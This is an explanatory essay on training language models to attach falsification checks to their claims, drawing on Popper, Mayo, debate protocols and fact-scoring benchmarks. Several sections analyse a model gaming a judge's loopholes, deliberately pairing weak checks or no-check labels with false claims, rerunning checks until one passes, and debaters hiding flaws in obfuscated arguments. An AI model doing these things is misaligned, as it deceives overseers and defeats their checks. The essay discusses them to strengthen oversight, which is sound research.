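# Training AI models to say how each of their claims could be checked

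## What it means to attach a check to a claim

Language models now write reports that each contain dozens of factual statements, and readers have to decide how far to rely on them. One proposal for making that easier is to train the model to attach a note to every statement, naming a procedure that could show the statement to be false. The procedure might be reading a source, repeating a calculation or waiting to see whether an event happens by a given date. If no procedure could settle the matter, as with an opinion about what is fair, the model writes that there is none.

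A *claim* is one statement in a model's output that a reader can assess separately. A *check* is a procedure for testing a claim, and a *check label* is a note that describes the check. A *no-check label* is a note that no check could settle the claim. The *overseer* is whoever decides whether to accept the output. This may be an editor, an ordinary user, or a second model standing in for either.

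The main reason to check individual claims is that even a low error rate per claim can leave many documents with at least one error. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos from company filings, then compared 77,272 claims in the memos with those filings. The filings contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If each of *n* claims is wrong with independent probability *p*, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or 48% for 50 claims with a 1.3% error rate. The real share was lower because errors bunched together in some memos. One memo on Home Depot listed a sales growth figure as "not disclosed" when the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. Anyone who opened the release at the right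 page would have caught this, but nothing in the memo gave readers a reason to look.

A check label gives the overseer a way to test a claim but doesn't show whether the claim is wrong. Labels therefore reduce the work of oversight only if the checks they suggest are quicker to run or better aimed than the ones the overseer would have thought of alone. A model could also use the label to help get a false claim accepted, by naming a useless check or writing that none exists.

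### An example: the town's buses

Suppose a model writes a short report on a town's bus service after a fare cut on some routes. The report makes five claims, and an honest set of labels for them might look like this.

| Claim | Kind of check | Check label |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly trips rose from 41,200 to 46,556. | Look it up | Read the operator's trip counts for the two months. False if either figure differs. |
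| That is a rise of 13%. | Compute it | Divide 46,556 by 41,200. False if the result is not 1.13. |
| The fare cut caused the rise. | Compare cases | Find similar routes with no fare cut over the same months. In serious doubt if trips there rose about as much. |
| Monthly trips will pass 50,000 by next March. | Wait for the date | Read the operator's counts up to and including March. False if no month exceeds 50,000. |
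| The fare cut was fair. | None | No check: value judgement. |

The division takes seconds and the lookup takes a few minutes. The comparison might take an analyst a week, and the forecast can't be checked until the predicted time arrives. Each label also covers only its own claim, so the 13% can pass the division check even if both trip counts are wrong.

The causal claim has the weakest check. If passengers switched from the full-fare routes to the cheaper ones, the comparison would show a large gap even though the town had gained few riders overall. A good label would mention this possibility. The no-check label applies only to the verdict on fairness. Claims about who saved money from the cut, and how much, are factual and would need their own labels.

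Some pipelines already routinely sort claims by the kind of check they need. Luo and colleagues gave every claim in their memos a "verification route". Their software matched reported values against the filings, recalculated computed changes, and searched the source text for narrative statements. Between 8% and 19% of the claims, depending on the agent, fell outside direct factual verification. A separate program assigned these routes after the memo was written, whereas under the proposal, the model that makes a claim also names its check. Both the hoped-for saving and the risk come from this difference.

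### Checks and supporting evidence

A model asked to back up the claim that a fare cut caused a rise in bus ridership could easily cite a passenger who has ridden more since the cut, or a newspaper article that credits the council for the rise. Even if both are genuine, neither tests the claim, because the model could have found them just as easily if a new school had caused the rise.

The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on this difference. He argued in *Science* (1957) that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory, and that they should count only when they come from a serious attempt to refute it. His good example was Einstein's prediction that starlight bends near the sun, which the eclipse observations of 1919 could have contradicted. His bad example was the psychologist Alfred Adler, whose cases did not test his theory because it fitted all of them. Adler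 explained a child's case to Popper without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience" as grounds for confidence.

Adler's cases lacked *severity*, which is the probability that a check fails if the claim is false, or P(check fails | claim false). "Did trips rise after the fare cut?" has almost no severity as a check on the claim that the fare cut caused the rise, because the answer is yes whatever the cause. The comparison with other routes has much more severity.

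A check can look rigorous and still have low severity. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) specifies a format in which AI agents attach a verification record to each claim, with four claim types (measurement, inference, analogy and citation) and a procedure for each. For an analogy with no recorded similarity score, the procedure returns "verified" if the similarity calculation produces any number. Kadaboina points this out and advises regulated users to reject such results, but an overseer who sees only the word "verified" would not know the check was this weak.

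Vague wording also prevents a claim from being checked. Popper described soothsayers making predictions so loose that they can hardly fail. "Ridership looks set to keep growing strongly" leaves little to write in a label, whereas "will pass 50,000 by next March" already more or less contains the check. A side benefit of requiring labels may be that models have to commit to specific claims.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a classic psychology puzzle to test whether eleven language models choose severe checks. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes new triples to learn whether they fit. If it guesses "numbers going up by two" and tries 6-8-10, it gets a yes even if the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Trying 1-5-9 would expose the mistake, because that triple breaks the guessed rule but still gets a yes. Without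 special prompting, all eleven models proposed more triples that agreed with their current guess than triples that broke it. Instructions borrowed from studies of human reasoning, such as building a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, raised the average rate at which models found the rule from 42% to 56%, and fine-tuning carried the habit over to a different puzzle.

This result is fairly encouraging for the proposal, since it suggests that training can make models more inclined to try to refute their guesses. However, it comes from a number game with instant answers. A test that fits the guess can still refute it when the true rule is narrower. The models were also of the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may need less help.

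Explanations are a poor substitute for checks. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition maths problems were correct. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With so few participants the drop means little, but the justifications showed no sign of helping. When language models did the judging, justifications from more accurate models tended to be *less* useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because those models' wrong answers came with more convincing arguments.

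### Correct and faithful citations

The most common check label in use today is a citation. A citation is *correct* if the source supports the claim, and *faithful* if the model actually relied on that source.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and then answers from them. In the paper's example, two models are asked, "What is the capital of Germany?" One reads a document which states that the capital is Berlin, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The other produces the same answer from its training, then looks for a document that agrees and cites the same one. The outputs are identical and both citations are correct, but the second is a case of *post-rationalisation*, which means finding a source for an answer the model already has. The paper therefore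 counts a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal influence on it, which no reader can establish from the text alone.

It probably doesn't matter much for the bus trips if the source the model cites differs from the one it used. If the model took 46,556 from a local newspaper but cited the operator's data, an overseer who opens the data can still find out whether the number is right. The difference matters more for the causal claim. Suppose the model names the comparison between routes as its ground but really relied on a press release from the council that cut the fares. An overseer who finds the comparison inconclusive may still give the model some credit for weighing evidence that it never weighed. The same problem arises with any check that is impractical to run, because the overseer ends up treating the label as a sign of care.

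### Judges, rewards and how they go wrong

To teach a model to write check labels, developers would probably use *reinforcement learning*. The model produces many outputs, each receives a score (the reward), and training adjusts the model to score higher. A simple program can score arithmetic. For work that such a program can't score, developers often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's output.

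Judge models have blind spots that a model in training can learn to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges that grade answers to maths problems. One judge accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of the problems, and the bare words "Thought process:" on 61%. When the researchers trained a small model on hard problems with this judge as its only source of reward, the model learned to give worthless answers of this sort in all three runs. They had planted the patterns in the model's earlier training; in control runs without planting, this behaviour did not appear within 300 training steps.

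The paper's more useful finding is about which loophole a model exploits first. The paper scores each pattern by multiplying how often the model already produces it by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest score.

If that applies to check labels, the no-check label looks like an obvious candidate. A model would write it often, because it is correct for many statements, and a judge can fault it only by thinking of a check that the model left out. A model under pressure to credit the fare cut could label the causal claim "no check: a matter of interpretation", and an overseer short of time would move on to the trip counts, which would leave them worse off than if they had no labels. This is a guess about how the two factors would combine, since Lyu and colleagues trained on maths answers,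 not labels.

A label that points to a source is easier to check than a label meaning there is nothing to look at, because only the first gives a checker something to compare with the claim. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, warn that a judge which accepts an agent's account without checking it may reward convincing but false reports of success. Their system, Sauron, checks the cited source before it accepts a claim as evidence. It compares exact values mechanically and passes interpretive claims to a separate model that sees only the claim and the cited passage.

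### Where the idea comes from

The proposal grew out of a narrower one. In *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer who goes by Ray complains that chatbots' citation links are a pain to open, so people rarely open them. Ray proposes that the AI find a primary source and answer with an exact quotation from it, naming the author. One click would expand the quotation into the full document. A "fast/dumb" AI would check that the quotation was copied correctly, which takes no judgement. Ray also wants every AI claim to come with a human who is responsible for it, and wants models to distinguish their own inferences from what the sources contain.

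A commenter objected that this works only when the fact already exists in quotable form, and that a model has nothing to quote when a user asks it to explain, synthesise or reason. Ray conceded that such requests are "most of what people want LLMs to do", and suggested that the model write its synthesis from retrieved sources and then check the result against them.

The objection applies to the bus report, where only the trip counts have a source to quote. Asking for checks instead of sources answers part of the objection. A reader can verify the 13% even if nobody has published it, and the forecast has a check even though no document could contain the answer yet. A summary is harder to check, because the natural way is to read the whole original and look for something important that the model left out, which is the work the reader hoped to avoid.

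In "provenance tracing", one of five ideas in *Design Sketches* (2025) by the research organisation Forethought, software breaks documents into small claims. It tags each claim with its context, whether it is new or taken from elsewhere, and whether it is a factual question or a personal opinion. It then follows the citations back towards the original data, computing a reliability score along the way. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, though errors could accumulate as models process other models' output, and full coverage would be expensive. Forethought also notes that readers could place little trust in AI output without sources, which would push developers towards output that people can audit. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) more simply suggests asking a model for an answer together with a way of verifying it.

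*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper-writing system that may come closer than any other existing system to attaching a check to each claim. As it drafts a research paper, it tags every factual claim with the log line, score file or reference behind it, and a verifier applies a different rule to each type of claim. None of the 337 references in its papers turned out to be invented, compared with up to 21% for competing systems. The tags record what supports a claim but not what would refute it, and the system removes them all before producing the final paper.

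## Arguments from theory about when a stated check saves work

Every check label gives the overseer more to read, so it has to save more time than it takes. Let *u* be the minutes needed to check a claim unaided, *r* the minutes needed to run the check given in the label, and *v* the minutes needed to confirm that this check tests the claim. Checking *n* claims takes *n* × *u* minutes without labels and *n* × (*r* + *v*) minutes with them. For a report with 40 claims, where *u* is 6, *r* is 1.5 and *v* is 1, the labels cut the work from 240 minutes to 100. These times are illustrative, and actual times would have to come from experiments with real checkers.

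A stated check stops saving time once *r* + *v* reaches *u*, which here happens at a confirmation time of 4.5 minutes. Some claims in the bus report would probably exceed that. Deciding whether the comparison routes are similar enough to test the fare-cut claim could take longer than comparing the trip counts. But anyone can see how to check the 13% rise, so a label that takes a minute to assess wastes time when the division takes seconds.

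Labels can save time even when many of them are useless, as long as the overseer spots the useless ones. Suppose a share *b* of the labels name useless checks, and that for each of these the overseer spends a minute finding this out and then checks the claim unaided. The average time per claim is then 2.5 + 4.5*b* minutes. If a quarter of the labels are useless, the 40 claims take 145 minutes, and labels save time until about 78% of them are useless. An overseer who skips the minute spent confirming that each check is useful finishes the report in an hour, but has no protection against checks that any claim would pass.

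The 240-minute baseline is also generous, since hardly anyone checks all 40 claims in a report. Someone who checks only ten without labels spends an hour. Checking all 40 with labels takes that person 40 minutes longer and covers 30 more claims.

Cunningham expects AI verification to help most where checking takes a lot of work. He counts "whether code passes a specific test" as easy to verify and "whether code fulfills a specification" as hard. A label replaces a hard question with an easier one, and *v* is the work the overseer does to make sure that the easier question still bears on the hard one. Developers could also try to lower *r* directly, as in prover-verifier training, which rewards a model for answers that a weaker model can check.

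Cunningham adds two short economic models, which he calls "very hasty". In one, a reader cares about the quality *q* of a document but sees only *s* = *q* + *p*, where *p* is polish. Judging by *s* used to work well enough, because better books tended to have better covers. Once language models make polish easy to produce, *s* becomes less informative and readers fall back on the author's reputation. If language models instead make *q* easy to observe, reputation matters less. Check labels could have either effect, because they help an overseer observe *q* if the overseer runs the checks, but only add to *p* if the overseer is reassured by their presence alone.

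The other model is about search. Someone has *n* ideas of unknown value and can check any one of them to learn its value, but each check subtracts *c* from the return. The best strategy is to keep checking until an idea beats a threshold, which is higher when *c* is smaller. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Cunningham's formula gives an expected return that rises from 0.32 with one idea to 0.40 with ten when *c* is 0.18, and from 0.48 to 0.79 when *c* is 0.02. So making checks easier is worth more when an AI model produces more ideas. The search model fits picking the best of ten drafts better than it fits checking every claim in one report, where a single bad claim can matter however good the others are.

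### What a passed check is worth

The overseer still learns very little from a quick check with low severity. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of statistics on Popper's idea. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she makes severity a minimum requirement for evidence, and in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2019), she calls agreement that falls short of it "bad evidence, no test".

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. Suppose that 80% of a model's claims are true, and that true claims pass a certain check 98% of the time. If false claims pass it 90% of the time, the probability that a passing claim is true is

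(0.80 × 0.98) / (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81.

The check has barely changed the overseer's belief. If false claims pass only 10% of the time, the same formula raises that belief to about 0.98. In a report with 40 claims, 8 of them false, the two checks compare as follows.

| | Weak check | Severe check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a false claim fails (severity) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Belief in a claim that passes | 0.81 | 0.98 |
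| Belief in a claim that fails | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| False claims caught, on average | 0.8 of 8 | 7.2 of 8 |

A model trying to get a false claim accepted raises its chance of success from 10% to 90% by naming the weak check instead of the severe one. If the overseer assumes that every claim that passes has passed a severe check, they give the claim a probability of 0.98 when 0.81 would be right.

The model can get this result without weakening all its labels. True claims nearly always pass both checks, so the model can give them severe checks and keep the weak ones for claims it knows to be false. The share of true claims among those that pass is still 0.81, but an overseer who samples the labels to judge their quality will find severe checks on four in five. Because the model must know which of its claims are false, this is a danger with deliberate deception more than with honest mistakes.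 The defence is the minute spent on *v*, since an overseer who recognises a weak check also has a reason to distrust the claim.

A model could also run several severe checks and report only one that passed. Mayo's chapter describes the case of Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who had to retract 58 papers because he had used fictitious data. The committees that investigated him also criticised the research culture around him, including the habit of repeating an experiment until it gave the desired result. They said that facts which might refute a hypothesis must have "at least an equal chance of emerging" as facts that confirm it. Repeating a check until it passes takes a language model little effort. If a false claim has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one. An overseer who sees only a single pass, on a check with a nominal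 severity of 0.90, should then give the claim a probability of about 0.91, not the 0.98 that would be right if the model had run only one check.

The obvious remedy is to have the model write the label before it runs anything. Rubin (2025) argues that letting researchers depart from a planned test after seeing their data, even to make the test more valid, reduces its severity by an unknown amount. A label written in advance therefore helps only if the model has to stick to it, or if the overseer can see every check the model tried.

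Mayo would object to using Bayes' rule here, because she holds that a well-tested claim is not the same as a probable one. The objection has some merit for AI output. If 99% of a model's claims are true, a claim that has passed the weak check is also about 99% likely to be true, but almost all of that confidence comes from the model's track record, which is little help in finding the one claim in a hundred that is wrong. An overseer needs the probability to decide what to rely on, but finding errors depends mostly on the check's severity, meaning how likely a false claim would be to fail it.

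Neither number is given in advance. Mayo finds this gap in Popper's account. He relied on tests that would probably expose a false claim, but because he rejected induction, he had no grounds for saying that any given test would do so. An overseer who accepts induction can estimate that probability by experiment. For example, the overseer could change a few trip counts in the bus report and see whether the lookup catches them, which would give a rough severity for lookups. This is much harder for causal claims, because someone first has to find cases in which the true cause is known.

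*How My Book Begins* (2019), the opening of Mayo's book on severe testing, quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the honesty he expected of scientists, "bending over backwards to show how you're maybe wrong". The calculations above suggest that a developer can't assume a model will do this when asked, since a model that makes only a small effort to show how it might be wrong gets more of its false claims accepted.

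### What a failed check refutes

The comparison between bus routes tests the fare-cut claim together with the assumption that nothing unrelated to fares raised the trip counts on routes where fares stayed the same. If the overseer finds that trips rose just as much on those routes, the claim seems to have failed. But those routes may have gained passengers because roadworks closed a nearby car park, or their counts may have risen because the operator fitted new counting machines that month.

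The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need background assumptions to derive any prediction from it. When the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they again kept the theory and proposed another planet, Vulcan, but Vulcan doesn't exist. The error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's later replaced.

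The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. This means that a model can always explain away a failed check.

One reply is to give each assumption a probability and use Bayes' rule to divide the blame. Suppose the overseer thinks the fare-cut claim is 80% likely and the background assumption 90% likely, independently of each other, and the comparison succeeds only if both are true. After a failure, the claim's probability drops to 29%. If the overseer had thought the background assumption only 60% likely, it would drop only to 62%. Mayo objects that people can adjust the starting probabilities until the blame falls where they want it. In this example, a model can defend its claim just by persuading the overseer that the passenger counters were unreliable.

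Mayo prefers to break such problems into parts. Her example is the discovery of prions, infectious proteins that cause diseases such as kuru. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contained nucleic acid, and the first preparations that seemed to have none could have resulted from a laboratory mistake. But the infectious material survived ultraviolet light, boiling and hospital disinfectants, all of which destroy viruses or bacteria. Substances that destroy proteins did work on it. If the agent had contained nucleic acid, at least one of the earlier treatments should have worked, and a skeptic would have needed a separate explanation for why each one failed. An overseer can do something similar by running two or three checks that depend on different assumptions, such as comparing routes and asking new passengers why they started taking the bus.

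According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Larry Laudan granted that people can rescue any hypothesis from any evidence, but denied that anyone had shown this to be reasonable in every case. The encyclopedia's reply is that, on Quine's view, the standards of what is reasonable are themselves open to revision. An overseer can largely avoid this problem by requiring the label to list its background assumptions before anyone runs the check, and by treating with suspicion any assumption that turns up only after a failure. The list makes labels longer, which raises *v*, but mainly for causal claims and forecasts, because a lookup needs almost no such list.

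### Checking only some of the claims

An overseer with 20 minutes can't check 40 claims, even at two and a half minutes each. They can check 8. If 2 of the 40 claims are false, a random sample of 8 includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (32 × 31) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.36.

Without labels, the overseer can check only 3 claims in 20 minutes, which gives a 15% chance of catching at least one of the two false claims. Labels raise the chance to 36%, which is still poor, and it is lower still if checks can miss errors. To have a 90% chance of including at least one of the two, the overseer would need to sample 27 claims, which takes over an hour even with labels. Sampling works far better when errors are widespread. If 10 of the 40 claims were false, a sample of 8 would include at least one of them 92% of the time.

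Sampling may do more good as a deterrent. Suppose an overseer checks one claim in five and each check catches 80% of false claims. The chance of catching any given lie is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the model gains *G* from a lie and receives a penalty *P* when caught, lying loses on average only if 0.16*P* is greater than *G*, so the penalty must exceed 6.25 times the gain, or 5.25 times if the model also loses the gain when caught. In reinforcement learning, both quantities are scores, so a developer can make the penalty as large as needed.

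The model's choice of check undermines this calculation too. If it attaches a check that catches only 10% of false claims, the penalty has to exceed 50 times the gain. If it labels a claim as having no check and the overseer samples only claims with checks, the chance of detection is zero and no penalty is large enough. The overseer therefore has to sample claims labelled as having no check as well, and someone has to judge whether a check was really unavailable.

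Large penalties have a drawback, because severe checks sometimes fail true claims (2% of the time in the earlier example). A model that faces a heavy penalty for every failure learns to make fewer or vaguer claims. A smaller penalty would be enough if, as some researchers argue, admitting a fault takes a model less effort than inventing a cover story.

### Conclusions that rest on many claims

Developers could also let an opponent choose the check, since an opponent trying to win has no reason to suggest a weak one. This is the idea behind *debate*, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

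In theory, oversight can take very little work when a claim comes with a stated check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In one of its protocols, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a long computation, and her opponent, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, then reads that step's output and its two inputs. For a computation with *m* steps this takes log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) + 3 bits, so a computation with about a million steps takes 23. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always finds a mistake if Alice has made one.

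In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report experiments with human debaters and judges in which dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two huge primes. A dishonest debater says it has no prime factors, and splits this into the claims that it has none below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater can run a quick test proving that the number does have factors, so at least one of the two claims is false. But to say which one, the honest debater would have to locate the factors, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and almost every claim that a judge looks at will be true.

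Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could notice that the dishonest argument is of a suspicious type. They were more worried by ordinary physics questions, where they found no way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long, with many steps that all have to hold. If each of 100 such steps is 99% certain, the conclusion is only 37% certain.

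A model could defend the fare-cut claim in the same way. To show that nothing else raised ridership, it might state, for each street and each week, that nothing unusual happened. Each statement could have a good check label. A critic who notices that trips rose just as fast on the full-fare routes has strong reason to think that something else raised ridership, but can't tell which of several thousand statements is wrong. Labelling every claim doesn't help the critic find the error, and may make the argument look more solid than it is.

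The main reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), changes the opponent's task. Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. He only estimates how likely each of her claims is to be true, and Alice scores by picking a claim where his estimate is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. Suppose she has made eight claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a one-in-eight chance of being false. Any claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only an eighth. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one in 64. Alice therefore scores almost nothing with an argument whose flaw even she can't locate.

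For Alice to win when she is right, her argument must be *stable*, which means that small errors in individual claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. The protocol rejects correct but unstable arguments because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. It also becomes impractical if Alice makes many claims at once, because the bound on Bob's computation grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* claims. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and a 37-digit number for 40, so a long report would have to be arranged in layers of a few claims each. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

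*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems and shows when spot checks are enough. In its example, Alice argues that a statistical assumption is sound because most papers in the field support it. If she says that two thirds of the papers do, and in truth there is no majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one paper picked at random from her two thirds, and eight independent picks raise that to 90%. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one misdescribed paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him instead point out that her argument is this sensitive, and she then loses.

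The same reasoning applies to arguments with several layers. If each claim rests on 99 others, the third layer down has about 970,000 claims. With two-thirds majorities at every layer, a random descent has at least a 1 in 64 chance of leading Bob to a false claim, so he needs a few hundred descents to be nearly sure of catching Alice. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgements as a black box. Using more of the structure of those judgements might help, but all existing theory treats them as a black box.

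These are theorems about idealised debaters, and nobody has shown that trained models would behave like them. They do suggest that, besides giving a check for each claim, a report could state how many of its supporting claims would have to fail before the conclusion did. If a single failure would be enough, then checking 8 out of 40 claims isn't sufficient. Mathematical proofs also fail if any step is wrong, but they can be trusted when a program checks every step.

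### Asserting only what has a certificate

So far the label has been an optional aid for the overseer. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, would require something like it in high-stakes matters such as law, health and politics. An AI system could answer a flat yes or no only if it presented a certificate that auditors could check and the public could contest. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined". Jülich takes the idea from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert that a mathematical object exists without a way to construct it.

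Jülich describes an invented scandal in which citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption over oil leases. A published standard splits the question into four parts: the secretary awarded the leases, the terms were unusually favourable, he received a benefit worth at least $500,000, and he received it in exchange for the leases. At first, the records show only that the benefit was between $300,000 and $800,000, and no official body has made a finding about an exchange. The chatbot answers "Undetermined" and lists what is missing. Later, a congressional committee reports that there was an exchange, and subpoenaed records show that the benefit was between $760,000 and $840,000. The chatbot may then answer yes. It could not have answered no earlier, because a lack of evidence for corruption does not prove innocence.

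"Undetermined" means that the available evidence doesn't settle a question, while a no-check label means that no evidence could. The example contains both. A citizen who accepts every finding can still ask why the threshold is $500,000. Some institution chose that number, and the choice is at least partly a value judgement. A model that answered yes without mentioning the threshold would hide that judgement.

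The central formal result, which Jülich calls the design lemma, is that a system can't give a certified yes or no to every question within its scope unless some procedure can decide all those questions. The system would itself be such a procedure, since anyone could ask it a question and read the certificate. If no such procedure exists, the system must sometimes answer without a certificate, treat missing evidence as a no, narrow its scope, or mark a question as open. The lemma follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it is a useful warning that a developer who rewards a model for giving every claim a decisive check will get some checks that don't decide anything.

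In terms of the cost model, certificates move work from readers to auditors. If an auditor spends 40 minutes confirming the checks in a report, a thousand readers don't each have to do the same. This saves work only if readers can trust the auditor, which Jülich acknowledges certificates can't guarantee. If the committee in the example were corrupt, its finding could still meet the published standard, and the chatbot would pass it on with a certificate attached.

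Jülich insists on certificates even for systems that are usually right, because a high average accuracy gives citizens nothing to challenge in a particular case. That seems reasonable for accusations against named people, but it would be a poor rule for most other uses, where many readers would rather have an answer that is 98% reliable than no answer. Jülich limits the proposal to high-stakes domains, acknowledges that it may be expensive to run, and leaves open how a system should identify the claims in free-flowing text.

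Declining to answer also has consequences. Jülich describes a benefits office that must decide a citizen's claim by a legal deadline while its system returns "Undetermined". Someone still has to choose between paying, refusing and asking for a human review, and groups with patchier records may get "Undetermined" more often. A falling rate of "Undetermined" does not show that a system has improved, because the operator may have quietly declared the hard questions out of scope rather than obtained better records.

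## Studies of splitting text into claims and marking those with no check

Before a model can label its claims, it has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. Researchers have studied this step mainly for another purpose, which is to score the accuracy of long answers after a model has written them. Suppose the bus report contains this sentence:

> The operator's popular fare cut lifted trips to 46,556 a month, and they could soon pass 50,000.

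A typical system handles it in four steps.

1. It selects the parts that evidence could show to be true or false. Most systems would drop "popular" as opinion and the last clause as speculation.
2. It splits the rest into two claims, that trips rose to 46,556 a month and that the fare cut caused the rise.
3. It restores missing context, such as the town and the month, so that each claim makes sense alone.
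4. It verifies each claim against whatever evidence a search turns up.

Some systems restore the context before they split the text into claims. In this example, the first step has already lost two claims that could be checked, because a passenger survey could test whether the cut was popular, and adding a date would make the forecast checkable.

A claim split from its sentence often can't be checked until its context is restored. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" leaves "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can look up without knowing who "he" is. A rule flags the pronoun, and a repair step replaces it with Einstein's name. The repaired claim is easy to check and is slightly wrong, because the committee didn't award him the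 1921 prize until 1922.

### FActScore and SAFE

Most later systems build on *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which scores a text by the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. The researchers asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and a second group checked each fact against Wikipedia. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

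When two annotators judged the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the chatbot. Annotation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated a chatbot's overall score with an error of less than 2%. It could still have misjudged more than 2% of the facts, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Those errors would mislead an overseer checking a single claim.

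FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they are specific and objective enough to roughly satisfy the first assumption. But 5 of the 30 unsupported facts they examined from the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI were subjective. In one, the chatbot copied a journalist's line calling the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements "heroic" without attributing it. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps all three assumptions.

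Another weakness is that a model can raise its score by writing less. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this by also rewarding quantity. If *S* of the *N* claims in an answer have support, and *K* is the number of supported claims expected of a full answer, then

precision = *S*/*N*, recall = min(*S*/*K*, 1), score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With *K* at 21, an answer with three claims, all supported, scores 0.25, while one with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, scores 0.87. SAFE also searches Google instead of Wikipedia, which keeps the evidence current, according to *HalluLens* (2025). It adds a step that rewrites vague references and another that discards irrelevant claims. But SAFE reuses FActScore's splitting instructions almost unchanged, including their assumption that every claim can be checked.

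### Extracting only the claims that have a check

This assumption fails for most of what people ask chatbots to write. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, list claims that SAFE extracted from ordinary text, including "I am 1000% better", "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place". Their system, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It skips advice, fiction and opinion.

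Three raters compared the two systems' lists of claims and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues saved time and money by leaving out its relevance filter, which might have removed some of the worst claims. But VeriScore does seem to tell kinds of text apart. It found 2.08 checkable claims per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in answers to everyday chatbot requests and 0.03 in short stories.

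Many claims that could be checked in principle remained unsettled when annotators checked them. The annotators compared 320 of the extracted claims with the top ten search results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for 42%. For example, the system couldn't support the claim that Japanese people before the Meiji era knew tigers as stuffed animals, because no search result mentioned both. VeriScore counts both inconclusive and contradicted claims as "unsupported", so a low score may mean that a model makes things up or only that it writes about obscure subjects. The annotators saw short extracts from web pages, and a current AI agent that opens the pages would probably settle more of these claims.

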